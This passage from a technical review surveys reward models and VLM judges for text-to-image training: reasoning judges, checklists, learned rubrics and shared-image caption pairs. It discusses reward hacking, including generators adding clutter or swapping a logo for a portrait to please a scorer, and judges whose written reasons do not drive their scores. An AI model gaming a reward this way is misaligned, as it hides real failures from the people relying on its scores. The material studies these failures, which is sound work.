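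These results show that size helps a generative judge. Wu and colleagues ran no matching series with an output layer, so the results do not show that such a layer prevents the same gains. HPSv3, which has an output layer, also became much more accurate with a larger network.

Wu and colleagues claim that large judges resist reward hacking, citing how widely the rewards vary late in training. If a generator finds one trick that always scores well, its outputs become alike and so do their rewards. The range of rewards narrowed early with the 1- and 2-billion-parameter judges but not with the 26-billion-parameter one.

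This is weak evidence. Rewards can also bunch together because the generator now satisfies most prompts, and they can stay spread out because the scorer is noisy. The variance also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score quadruples the variance without changing any ranking, which complicates the paper's comparison of a "yes" probability with an output layer, since the two may use different scales. The human ratings are better evidence that the higher score reflects a real improvement, but the evaluators only checked whether the requested elements were present, so their ratings could miss a loss of visual quality.

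### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that writes out its reasoning first can count the flowers and check the colours, then use what it wrote to score the image. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM to do this. They argue that without such training, even a capable VLM makes a poor pointwise judge because its scores are too noisy. Images of similar quality can get markedly different scores from one query to the next, and group-relative training passes that noise on to the generator.

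As evidence, they report that their judge was a better reward than the untrained Qwen3-VL-32B, a model four times its size, for every generator they tried. The two chose between images about equally well on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 (64.2% and 64.1%), which fits the explanation that noise in single-image scores made the difference. But noise may be only part of the reason, because training also taught the smaller judge what people prefer, and it led by 69.8% to 66.9% on another benchmark, GenAI-Bench.

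Existing preference datasets rarely record why people chose an image, so Wang and colleagues had a larger VLM supply reasons for about 80,000 human choices. The procedure had four steps:

1. The larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, saw both images and the human choice. It wrote a justification and scored each image from 1 to 4 on aspects such as faithfulness to the prompt and physical quality.
2. The same VLM then read the justification without the human choice and tried to work out which image people had picked. About 72% of the justifications passed this check.
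3. With an accepted justification as a hint, the VLM wrote a critique and scores for each image alone.
4. The smaller VLM learned to write both kinds of judgement without seeing the human choice.

Showing the human choice to the larger VLM mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained the smaller VLM on judgements written without that choice, its accuracy on the first benchmark was 57.4%, below the 59.4% it had reached with no training. But because the template asks for a winner on each aspect, a justification could pass the check in the second step by naming the winner instead of describing the images. Even a justification that predicts the choice may not be people's reason for making it.

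Critiques can also help improve images after they are scored. In Wang and colleagues' Generate–Critique–Refine loop, the judge describes what is wrong with an image and rewrites the prompt to correct it, and the generator produces a new image. A single score would not be enough for this, because it doesn't identify what to change. On several benchmarks, the loop matched or beat RL without changing the generator's weights.

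A written critique can be useful without being the cause of the score. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how closely the two are connected in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about two images and then choose one. A frozen copy of the original VLM, the "listener", read the reasoning without the final answer and scored the same images. The further its scores were from the judge's, the less often the judge matched human choices. Disagreement between the listener and the judge is a useful warning, but it does not prove that bad reasoning caused the errors, because difficult pairs could produce both the disagreement and the errors.

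They then added the listener's response to the judge's training reward:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,\max(0,\;p-0.5)$$

The first term is 1 if the answer is in the right format, the second is 1 if the choice is correct, and each is 0 otherwise. $p$ is the probability that the listener gives to the image people preferred. A correct choice earns 1.7 if the reasoning brings $p$ to 0.9, but 1.5 if it leaves $p$ at 0.5 or below.

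The extra term barely changed accuracy on ImageReward, from 67.2% to 67.4%. Accuracy rose from 72% to 76% (each with an uncertainty of 1.2 points) on 5,139 pairs from newer generators, chosen because voters clearly agreed. The share of answers that contradicted their own reasoning, as judged by another language model, fell from 10.1% to 8.3%.

In a further test, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues replaced all of the judges' reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking." The ordinary judge scored 73%, no worse than before, so its written reasons were not improving its verdicts. The judge trained with the listener fell from 76% to 70%. Anyone who reads a judge's reasons to find out why an image scored badly would first need a test like this to check whether those reasons affect the verdict.

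### Knowledge and instructions

Supporters of generative judges also argue that a VLM has learned from such a wide range of images and text that it may recognise an unusual object or style that appears in no preference dataset. *Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this knowledge already lets a VLM judge many images well. Annotators scored images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps for alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. The untrained Qwen3.5-27B ranked two images for the same prompt in the annotators' order 74.4% of the time, rising to 95.4% for pairs whose scores differed by more than half a point. Training mainly improved its judgments of pairs with closer scores.

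That result depends on a large, recent model. The 9-billion-parameter version scored only 75.0% on the clear pairs. The annotators also followed detailed written criteria, which probably makes their scores easier for a VLM to reproduce than a free choice between two pictures.

Developers can also change what the judge rewards by editing its instruction. Changing a preference model would require new votes, or at least a new selection of old ones. NVIDIA's instruction, for example, tells the judge not to penalise blur or grain when the prompt asks for it. Developers can write a checklist or rubric for each prompt as well.

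However, some standards are hard to put into an instruction. Jin and colleagues gave their annotators 15 to 20 example images for each of five score levels on each of four dimensions. At 15 images per level, the examples alone would take 307,200 tokens, too many to show a reward model every time it scores an image. The annotators could also compare an image with others made from the same prompt, which a pointwise judge cannot do. Jin and colleagues therefore trained the judge on the annotators' scores, which makes the criteria harder to change.

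### Cost, coarse scores and Z-Reward

Written reasoning takes a lot of compute. The reasoning judges that Jin and colleagues trained wrote about 750 tokens per judgement, while a judge that only gives a score writes one. NVIDIA's training run used at least 307,200 images, not counting those in rejected groups, and judging them at 750 tokens each would take about 230 million tokens.

Written scores are also coarse, and the problem can get worse as generators improve. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues trained a judge to predict the absolute scores in ImageReward, which come from images by older generators. The judge gave most images from newer generators the top score, and its choices between them were close to random.

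Z-Reward is an attempt to keep the benefit of reasoning without either problem. A 27-billion-parameter teacher reasons about one image and one dimension, such as realism, and then gives a probability to each possible score. Jin and colleagues use the expected score $\mu$, so 3.8 and 4.2 stay distinct. If the annotated score is $\hat s$, one part of the teacher's training reward is

$$1 - \frac{|\mu-\hat s|}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}$$

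On a scale from 1 to 5, one part of the reward is 0.9 when the teacher's expected score for an image is 3.6 and the annotated score is 4.0. Another part rewards the teacher for matching the annotated gap between two images. A lead larger than that gap lowers the reward, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the preferred image's lead grows. The teacher also learns from the annotated scores by ordinary supervised training.

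A 9-billion-parameter student then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities from only the image and prompt. It writes no reasoning, and gradients can pass from its expected score into the generator. Jin and colleagues compared these methods with others on their own test set. The figures are the share of pairs that each judge ranked in the same order as the annotators.

| Training method | Reasons in writing | 27 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
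|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 74.4% | 65.6% |
| Supervised training on scores | No | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| RewardDance, retrained on the same task | No | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| Standard group-relative RL | Yes | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| Z-Reward teacher method | Yes | 89.6% | 84.0% |
| Z-Reward student method | No | Not applicable | 88.6% |

The student model scored within a point of its teacher. It also outperformed a 9-billion-parameter model trained to generate its own reasoning, so training a small judge to copy a large judge's scores seems to work better than training it to reason. All of these figures come from a test set that the team built with its own annotation process, so they may not carry over to other people's choices.

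Jin and colleagues also trained a generator with the student's gradients and asked professional annotators to compare its images with the original generator's on 400 prompts. The annotators judged the new image better on more prompts than they judged it worse, a difference of 41.3 percentage points. This shows the student works as a reward, but the test included no generator trained against a scalar preference model.

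The student also lacks one of the main advantages of a generative judge, because it returns a score for each dimension without reasons to inspect. Even the teacher's reasons may not fully explain its scores. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that training directly on scores can weaken the connection between reasons and scores, though they saw this in only a minority of cases.

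## Judging by checklist and rubric

A single verdict is hard to use when a prompt has many requirements. The prompts in Ban and colleagues' benchmark Arena-T2I Hard average about 430 words, and the best generator they tested met about 85% of the requirements. A strict judge asked whether each of those images matches its prompt would answer "no" almost every time. The probability of "yes" might still separate the images, but a drop from 0.7 to 0.6 doesn't show what went wrong. Splitting the prompt into many small questions produces a graded score, and people can check each answer.

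### A checklist with dependencies

In Ban and colleagues' method, Gemini-3-Pro writes a checklist from the prompt alone, before there is an image. Each question covers one fact and lists the questions it depends on. If the prompt is "a red mug on a wooden table, two lemons to the left of the mug, and a note that reads 'Back at five'", a question about the mug's colour depends on whether the mug is there, and a question about where the lemons are relative to the mug depends on whether both are there.

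Suppose the generator draws a red teapot instead of a mug and misspells the note. A judge that has to answer every question might treat the teapot as the mug, as in the last column.

| Question | Depends on | With dependencies | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a mug? | None | No | No |
| 2. Is the mug red? | 1 | Zero, not asked | Yes |
| 3. Is there a table? | None | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Is the table wooden? | 3 | Yes | Yes |
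| 5. Is the mug on the table? | 1, 3 | Zero, not asked | Yes |
| 6. Are there lemons? | None | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Are there exactly two lemons? | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Are the lemons to the left of the mug? | 1, 6 | Zero, not asked | Yes |
| 9. Is there a note? | None | Yes | Yes |
| 10. Does the note read "Back at five"? | 9 | No | No |

The reward is the share of questions answered "yes":

$$s(x,c) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} y_q$$

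Here $Q$ is the set of questions for prompt $c$. The value $y_q$ is 1 if the judge answers "yes" to question $q$ and every question that $q$ depends on also has the value 1, and 0 otherwise. The image scores 0.5 with dependencies and 0.8 without them.

The missing mug lowers the score by four points out of ten, and the misspelled note lowers it by one. An object therefore counts for more when the prompt describes it in more detail. The amount of detail is often a fair guide to what the user cares about, but someone who describes the lemons in three clauses may still care most about the note.

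Dependencies also spread the judge's mistakes. In one test, Gemini-3-Flash found a requested peepal tree when given the questions one at a time, but not when given the whole list at once. Missing the tree also removed the points for its green leaves and the sunlight filtering through it.

On balance, dependencies seem to help. Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without them, adding PickScore to the reward both times. Gemini-3-Flash preferred the version trained with dependencies in 54.2% of comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so the advantage is probably real but small. Questions written for each prompt also beat a fixed list of 15 general questions, by 53.4% to 46.6%.

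### Arena-T2I Hard

The benchmark has 310 prompts that users submitted to Arena between January and March 2026. Ban and colleagues chose long prompts that produced many questions, an average of 30.8 per prompt. Gemini-3-Flash judged images from 11 closed systems. The table lists six of these systems, with their scores on DPG-Bench, an older checklist benchmark whose prompts average about 70 words.

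| System | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench | Place on Arena's public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 0.970 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 0.965 | 8 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 0.970 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 0.956 | 29 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 0.609 | 0.947 | 15 |
| Ideogram v3 | 0.523 | 0.894 | 42 |

The 11 systems' scores span 33 points on the new benchmark and 8 on DPG-Bench. Recraft V4 follows long prompts much better than its public ranking suggests, and Hunyuan much worse. Ban and colleagues conclude that voters sometimes put looks before details. Different prompts may also explain part of the mismatch, because the public votes cover ordinary requests and the benchmark covers extreme ones. The rank correlation between the benchmark and public rankings still works out at about 0.64 across the 11 systems.

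The ranking of systems depends little on which model writes the questions. When GPT-5.4 wrote them instead of Gemini-3-Pro, every system's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved more than one place. On individual prompts, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.67. The choice of question writer could matter more in training, because errors on single prompts average out across a benchmark but not within a training group.

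### Learning rules from human choices

A checklist drawn from the prompt covers what the user asked for, but not why people prefer one faithful image to another. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learn a rubric of about 20 general rules from human choices and apply it to every prompt. The procedure has four steps:

1. Gemini-3-Flash sees 256 pairs of images with the human choices. It explains each choice and turns the explanations into rules.
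2. A smaller VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, checks every image against every rule. The score for a rule is the probability of "yes".
3. A regression gives each rule a weight and discards the rules that add little.
4. Software picks 16 pairs that the weighted rules still rank wrongly. Gemini explains what the rules missed and proposes new ones.

Kao and colleagues repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds and keep the rules that did best on separate pairs. They stop using a pair after it has come up four times, because its human label may be noise.

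Write $s_j(x,c)$ for the score of image $x$ on rule $j$ and $w_j$ for the rule's weight. The image's reward is $r(x,c)=\sum_j w_j\,s_j(x,c)$, and the regression minimises

$$-\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_w^{i},c^{i}) - r(x_l^{i},c^{i})\big) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $x_w^{i}$ is the image that people chose in pair $i$ and $x_l^{i}$ is the other one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. AutoRubric-T2I therefore fits a preference model whose inputs are answers to readable rules instead of a network's internal values. It also keeps that model's assumptions, including one underlying quality per image and no cyclic preferences.

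The second term is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. If a rule improves the predictions too little to offset the penalty, its weight becomes exactly zero. Kao and colleagues also drop rules with negative weights, so that satisfying a rule never lowers the reward.

In one of the learned rubrics, a rule about sophisticated lighting has a weight of 1.52 and a rule about a coherent subject has a weight of 1.32. Suppose image A scores 0.9 on lighting and 0.8 on coherence, image B scores 0.4 and 0.9, and they tie on everything else. A's weighted total is higher by $1.52 \times 0.5 - 1.32 \times 0.1 = 0.63$, so the model predicts that 65% of people will prefer A.

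Readable rules can expose a bias that would stay hidden in HPSv3. The rubric learned from HPSv3's data includes a rule that puts atmosphere above "text fidelity or object counts" when an image looks much better overall. That rule has a weight of 0.76, compared with 0.50 for a rule that the image should include every requested object. A developer who cares about object counts can delete the first rule.

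However, the weights are harder to interpret than they look, because several rules overlap and can split the credit for a single quality. The rule about atmosphere also requires a comparison, although the judge sees only one image at a time.

### Criteria written for each prompt

A portrait and a logo can fail in different ways, so other researchers train a VLM to write new criteria for each case before it scores anything. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, do this with a pairwise judge. Given a prompt and two images, RubricRM writes a few criteria, assigns them weights that add up to 1 and describes what each score from 0 to 4 means. It then scores both images. One training example, for a person lying with legs raised next to a dog, looks like this:

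| Criterion | Weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct anatomy | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Separation of the subjects | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the training rubrics and scores with the human choice in view, and Kan and colleagues discarded any whose totals contradicted that choice. RubricRM first learned to imitate complete examples. It then went through RL on about 15,000 further pairs, with Gemini's rubric fixed and a reward of

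$$R = \sum_i w_i\,b_i\,\phi_i, \qquad b_i = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_i - \Delta_i^{\text{ref}}|}{8}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is RubricRM's score for image A minus its score for image B on criterion $i$, and $\Delta_i^{\text{ref}}$ is Gemini's. The factor $\phi_i$ is 1 if the two differences agree on which image is better, 0.6 if only one of them is a tie, and 0.1 if they have opposite signs. If RubricRM gives the images 1 and 0 for anatomy instead of 0 and 0, the reward for that criterion is $0.875 \times 0.6 = 0.525$ instead of 1. This reward trains RubricRM to score the images, while it learns to choose criteria by imitating Gemini.

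The criteria vary somewhat between runs. When Kan and colleagues generated five rubrics for the same request, the criteria had an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.56 for unrelated types of request. The weights of matching criteria differed by 0.10 on average. Since each rubric has about four criteria, this difference is about 40% of a typical weight, which is enough to reverse a close decision.

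In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a pointwise version, the Thinking Reward Model. From the prompt and one image, it writes yes/no criteria for prompt alignment, visual quality and aesthetics. It then answers them, summarises each of the three areas and gives a final score. Because the model writes the criteria with the image as input, it can add one about a malformed hand that no one could have predicted from the prompt. But it can also apply different criteria to two images for the same prompt, which may account for part of the difference between their scores. The model makes a new judgement for the final score instead of counting the answers, so it can give more weight to a serious fault, but the score is not guaranteed to follow from the answers.

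Bai and colleagues first trained the model on about 48,000 annotated cases of image generation and editing, then used RL on about 4,000 preference pairs. When they tried a reward based on the Bradley-Terry formula, which always increases with the gap between the preferred and rejected images' scores, scores for preferred images kept rising and scores for the others kept falling. Their replacement compares each score with the average score of the other image and gives full reward once the gap exceeds a margin, 0.05 for image generation. If the rejected image averages 0.60, scores of 0.66 and 0.95 for the preferred image earn the same reward, so the model can score one good image slightly above another without losing reward.

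*Auto-Rubric as Reward*, a 2026 paper by Tian and colleagues, presents a method that doesn't require training the VLM. As Kan and colleagues describe it, an existing VLM writes and checks yes/no criteria for the prompt, then uses them to make one overall choice between two images.

### Accuracy and effect on generators

The accuracy figures below come from the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, which has 1,000 expert-labelled pairs. HPSv3 scores about 60% on it. The last column shows how training against each reward changed Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. TIIF automatically tests how well images follow instructions, and the figures are for its short prompts.

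| Method | VLM used as judge | Preference accuracy | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena checklist (Ban and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-27B | Not applicable | Checklist score up 8% |
| AutoRubric-T2I (Kao and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.5% | TIIF 65.3 to 71.6 |
| RubricRM (Kan and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | 72.0% | Not part of the main experiments |
| Thinking Reward Model (Bai and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | 67.9%, leaving out ties | TIIF 72.9 to 78.0 |

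These accuracies are not a fair ranking of the methods. RubricRM takes both images as input together, while AutoRubric-T2I and the Thinking Reward Model score each image separately. RubricRM also starts from a stronger VLM, which reached about 66% as a pairwise judge before any further training.

Comparisons within each paper are more informative. Kao and colleagues found that their learned rules raised the pointwise accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 58.0% (counting ties as half) to 62.5%. Kan and colleagues trained the same VLM on the same pairs with and without rubrics. Before the RL stage, accuracy was 70.3% with rubrics and 66.4% with human choices alone. The rubrics contained both written criteria and detailed scores from Gemini, which reaches 74.4% on this test. The gain may have come from writing criteria, or RubricRM may have benefited mainly from copying a stronger judge.

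Results from generators trained with these rewards are encouraging, but most rely on automatic scoring. The checklist gain is the least well supported, because Ban and colleagues measured it with the same reward they used for training. In a similar run on FLUX.1-dev, the checklist score rose by 6.8% while PickScore fell by 2.5%. The Thinking Reward Model improved three generators on every benchmark that Bai and colleagues used, including the detector-based GenEval, where Stable Diffusion's score rose from 0.66 to 0.72. Its TIIF gain can't be compared directly with AutoRubric-T2I's, because the two papers report different scores for the generator before training.

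Training against HPSv3 itself raised the TIIF score to only 68.8, compared with 71.6 for the rules AutoRubric-T2I learned from 256 of HPSv3's pairs. Kao and colleagues also showed 30 graduate students images from four versions of the generator, and the students picked the AutoRubric version 44.8% of the time, when chance would give 25%. The study covered only 20 prompts, however, so the result could change with different prompts. The method also needs a lot of compute, because scoring an image against 20 rules takes 20 passes through the VLM.

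### What a list leaves out

A checklist built from a prompt mostly gives points for things that are present. Ban and colleagues tell Gemini not to write questions about anything the prompt neither mentions nor implies. An image with a parrot on the table beside the red mug would therefore lose no points, and a generator might learn to fill its pictures with extra objects. Ban and colleagues did not test whether this happens, though Arena's later training recipe adds constraint questions and hack detectors. Clutter can also appear without checklists. Kao and colleagues show a generator trained against HPSv3 adding a person to a picture of a chef's hat and a snowball and still receiving a high score.

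The question writer can also fail to foresee a fault. A mug with two handles would pass all ten questions in the example above. AutoRubric-T2I learns from such failures between rounds, and the Thinking Reward Model can generate a criterion about the handles from the image itself. Neither paper's main experiments measure how many unforeseen faults its method catches.

Ban and colleagues directly tested whether judges say "yes" too easily. A person answered 1,810 checklist questions about 100 images, and they compared the answers with those of three VLMs. Qwen3-VL-32B recognised 99% of the satisfied requirements but only 49% of the failures. It tended to make mistakes on fine details, such as which of the god Vishnu's hands held a sword. The two stronger judges, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, caught between 81% and 85% of the failures.

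When a judge misses failures, the scores of good and bad images move closer together. Suppose one image meets 26 of 30 requirements and another meets 20. At Qwen3-VL-32B's error rates, their expected scores are about 0.93 and 0.83, so the gap between them is half its true size. Group-relative training would widen the gap again, but it would also amplify the judge's random errors.

It is still unclear whether a checklist can capture visual appeal. Ban and colleagues replaced PickScore with a second checklist that asked about qualities such as colour harmony and balanced composition. Gemini-3-Flash chose the generator trained with PickScore in 51.7% of comparisons, a lead of about one standard error, and the longer checklist took roughly ten times as much computation. On faithfulness alone, as far as software could infer it from the judge's comments, the generator trained only with checklists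 won 60.3% of the time. No people voted in this comparison, so it is weak evidence that appeal is hard to capture in a checklist.

On HPSv3's own test set, HPSv3 predicts 74.0% of human choices. The rules that Kao and colleagues learned from the same source predict 63.9% with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge and 70.0% with Gemini-3-Flash, so much of the shortfall seems to come from the VLM that applies the rules. The remaining four points could reflect qualities that no rule describes, or just that the rules were learned from 256 pairs and HPSv3 from more than a million.

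## Can the scorer see whether the prompt was followed?

Unlike a judge with a checklist, a scalar preference model isn't given a list of facts to look for in an image. To recognise that a picture of three giraffes fails a prompt for four, it must either keep that ability from the network it started as or learn it from people's choices. Su and colleagues found that training on human choices weakens this ability, which they measured by testing how well scorers match images to text.

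### One image, two captions

Preference tests normally compare two images for one prompt. A scorer can do well by favouring the better-looking image, even if the prompt has little effect on its scores. To avoid this, Su and colleagues held the image $x$ fixed and scored it against a correct caption $c_w$ and an incorrect one $c_l$. The scorer is right if $r(x,c_w) > r(x,c_l)$, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

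They built eight such tests from five existing benchmarks of composition, position and counting. In one of them, Winoground, the two captions name the same things in different arrangements, such as "a mug on a book" and "a book on a mug". A scorer that only detects which objects are present cannot distinguish the captions.

| Scorer | Human preference pairs | Winoground | Positions (WhatsUp) | Counting (CV-Bench) | Average of all eight tests |
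|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 57.1% | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 68.5% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 66.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 56.6% | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% | 89.4% |

The older preference models score close to chance on the three tests shown. CLIP does too, so much of their weakness comes from the network they were built on. HPSv3 is built on a far stronger network and does better overall, but not in every case. When the incorrect caption added an invented object or attribute, HPSv3 chose the true caption 79.9% of the time, while the much smaller ImageReward chose it 96.1% of the time.

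Su and colleagues treat the last two rows as results from before and after preference training. On this reading, the training raised accuracy on human choices by 10 points and lowered accuracy on Winoground by more than 16 points.

Some of the gap may come from the difference between two generations of VLM, because HPSv3 started from the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B. Ma and colleagues report this starting model, and the training settings published by MizzenAI, the company behind HPSv3, confirm it.

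Su and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence, because the same network is tested before and after training. They trained Qwen3-2B, a VLM with 2 billion parameters, on ImageReward's human comparisons. Its preference accuracy rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, while its average on the eight tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. On WhatsUp it dropped from 91.2% to 73.2%. A second small VLM, SmolVLM2-2.2B, fell from 76.1% to 69.4% on average and gained less than 3 points of preference accuracy. Training therefore did lower the average scores, but by about 7 points in these runs, roughly half the loss that the HPSv3 comparison suggests. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) reports a similar pattern on prompts for unusual aesthetics, where most preference models did worse than CLIP and BLIP networks without preference training.

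### Beauty as a shortcut

Su and colleagues blame the training pairs. Two images made for the same prompt often differ in both looks and correctness, so a network can predict many choices between them by learning what people find attractive, without learning to count objects.

They make this precise by splitting the score in two. The image-only part is the image's average score over all prompts,

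$$r^x(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[r(x,c)\big]$$

and the prompt-dependent part is whatever remains, $\tilde r(x,c) = r(x,c) - r^x(x)$. For an ordinary pair, the gap that enters the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c) = \big[r^x(x_w)-r^x(x_l)\big] + \big[\tilde r(x_w,c)-\tilde r(x_l,c)\big]$$

In the earlier example, the prompt asks for four giraffes; image A shows three in golden light, and image B shows four under a grey sky. Suppose their image-only parts are 2.0 and 0.5 and their prompt-dependent parts are −0.3 and 0.3. A then scores 1.7 and B 0.8, so the image with the wrong count scores higher. If the voter also picked A, training widens the gap, which it can easily do by raising A's image-only part. A vote for B does not necessarily teach the network to count, because the network can fit that vote by scoring grey skies higher. The network benefits from counting only when training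 includes many pairs in which the better-looking image has the wrong count.

Now keep image A and vary the caption. The gap becomes

$$\big[r^x(x)+\tilde r(x,c_w)\big] - \big[r^x(x)+\tilde r(x,c_l)\big] = \tilde r(x,c_w)-\tilde r(x,c_l)$$

The 2.0 that picture A gets for its golden light is in both scores and cancels, so the picture's beauty can't help lower the loss. To do that, the network has to score the picture higher with "three giraffes" than with "four giraffes".

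However, terms that depend only on the caption do not cancel, so a network could still take a shortcut by learning which captions are plausible without using the image. For example, reversing "a lamp above a table" gives "a lamp under a table", which would be unusual in any photograph. The pairs are safer when each caption is correct for some other image, because plausibility then doesn't indicate which caption matches the image.

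*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example of the part of existing models' scores that depends only on the image. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 favoured attractive faces when the caption was "a photo of a face", which fits every picture in the test, and the bias persisted with other captions. The paper suggests that preference training causes the bias, since many of these models started as CLIP, which served as a control. Su and colleagues saw a likely consequence when a generator trained against HPSv3 was given a prompt for a flat vector logo on a white background and produced a photorealistic portrait on a black one.

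### Three repairs that fell short

Before changing the data, Su and colleagues tried three times to protect the VLM's abilities during training, each time using Qwen3-2B and ImageReward's comparisons. Their standard run trained the last nine layers of the language model and a new output layer, while keeping the image encoder frozen.

The first attempt was to change the network less, either by training only the last four layers or by using low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. Both methods kept slightly more visual understanding but lost some preference accuracy, and neither came close to the visual understanding the VLM had before preference training.

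Next they averaged the weights of the trained and untrained networks:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{trained}}$$

In other settings, merging has combined the strengths of two models. Here, preference accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 1$, with no merging. Visual understanding fell below a straight line between the two endpoints and was especially poor when $\lambda$ was small.

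In the third attempt, they dropped the output layer and put the two images' probabilities of "Yes" straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. Visual understanding started near the untrained level and declined only mildly, but preference accuracy was about 2 points lower. Using probabilities in the loss may explain some of the difference. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the model can never predict a choice with more than 73% confidence, however clear the choice is. Using logits instead would remove that limit.

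The third result also casts doubt on Su and colleagues' description of the effect in the other runs as forgetting. The earliest checkpoints had the worst visual understanding, whereas a network that gradually forgets should get worse as training goes on. The new output layer starts with random weights and must learn from scratch how to read the network's internal state, so the VLM may still hold information about the image that the layer does not use. The score is equally poor under either explanation, but the experiment gives some support to Wu and colleagues' argument that an added layer wastes some of the information in a VLM.

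### Adding pairs that share an image

Su and colleagues' remedy, CrossPairs, adds training pairs that each consist of one image and two captions. They made the pairs from existing datasets, so they needed no new images or human labels.

| Source | Pairs | How the incorrect caption differs |
|---|---|---|
| TallyQA, everyday scenes | 10,318 | The count is off by one |
| SpatialSense, photographs | 9,712 | The relation is reversed, such as left for right |
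| CLEVR, computer-rendered shapes | 8,750 | Two objects swap attributes |
| VSR, photographs | 6,664 | The relation is reversed |
| ColorSwap, AI-generated images | 2,000 | Two objects swap colours |

These 37,444 pairs made up 24% of the training set, and the rest were ImageReward's comparisons. The loss, output layer and training settings stayed the same. The results for Qwen3-2B were as follows.

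| Test | Untrained | Preference pairs only | With shared-image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference pairs | 55.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Average of all eight visual tests | 85.4% | 78.4% | 85.3% |
| Winoground | 75.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Positions (WhatsUp) | 91.2% | 73.2% | 92.2% |
| Relations (CV-Bench) | 87.3% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| Counting (CV-Bench) | 60.4% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

The added pairs restored the average almost completely without lowering preference accuracy, but the gains were uneven. Counting rose well above the untrained level, which offset Winoground in the average, where about half the loss remained. The added pairs lowered the score on the CV-Bench relations test, even though two of the five sources cover spatial relations. With SmolVLM2, the same mixture raised the average from 69.4% to 73.6%, still short of the original 76.1%.

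These tests have the same form as the new training pairs, so some improvement was to be expected. MJ-Bench is a stricter check. In this benchmark, people judged which of two generated images better fits a shared prompt. Accuracy on it rose from 62.4% to 68.0% overall, and by 7 points on prompts about actions, which none of the altered captions target.

MJ-Bench also avoids a weakness in the caption tests. Preference training does not make scores comparable across prompts, but caption tests compare them anyway. A shift in all the scores for one prompt can therefore change the test result without affecting how the model ranks images for that prompt. This may account for some of the apparent loss of visual understanding. *HPSv3++* (2026), which extends HPSv3, reports 69.0% accuracy for HPSv3 on the same part of MJ-Bench. If both teams ran the benchmark the same way, HPSv3 is about as good there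 as Su and colleagues' improved model, which beats it by almost 9 points on the caption tests.

### Effects on generated images

Su and colleagues then used the scorers to select images and to train generators, and measured the results with GenEval. When the scorers picked the best of 50 images, theirs reached 64.5% on the fast generator SD-Turbo and 78.1% on FLUX.1-Schnell, compared with 62.4% and 75.7% for the next-best scorers. The 4.0% average gain reported in the abstract is consistent with a comparison against the average of all seven rivals, not the best one.

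Plain CLIP came second on FLUX.1-Schnell, narrowly ahead of HPSv3, although it did much worse on the caption tests. Those tests are therefore only a rough guide to how well a scorer selects images. Training without the shared-image pairs made selection only slightly worse, and not for every combination of generator and number of images.

In RL the difference was much larger. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT on Pick-a-Pic prompts. The generator's GenEval score fell from about 46% after 10 iterations to about 39% after 50 when the reward model was trained only on preference pairs, but rose to 61.5% when the reward model was trained with shared-image pairs. This is probably because a small bias towards beauty can build up as RL keeps moving the generator towards images that score higher.

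The 61.5% is less impressive as an absolute figure. Su and colleagues trained the generator without classifier-free guidance, and Zheng and colleagues report about the same score, 63%, for it with guidance and no RL. The comparison between reward models still holds because Su and colleagues used the same training conditions for each, but they estimate sampling error only for best-of-N, not for RL.

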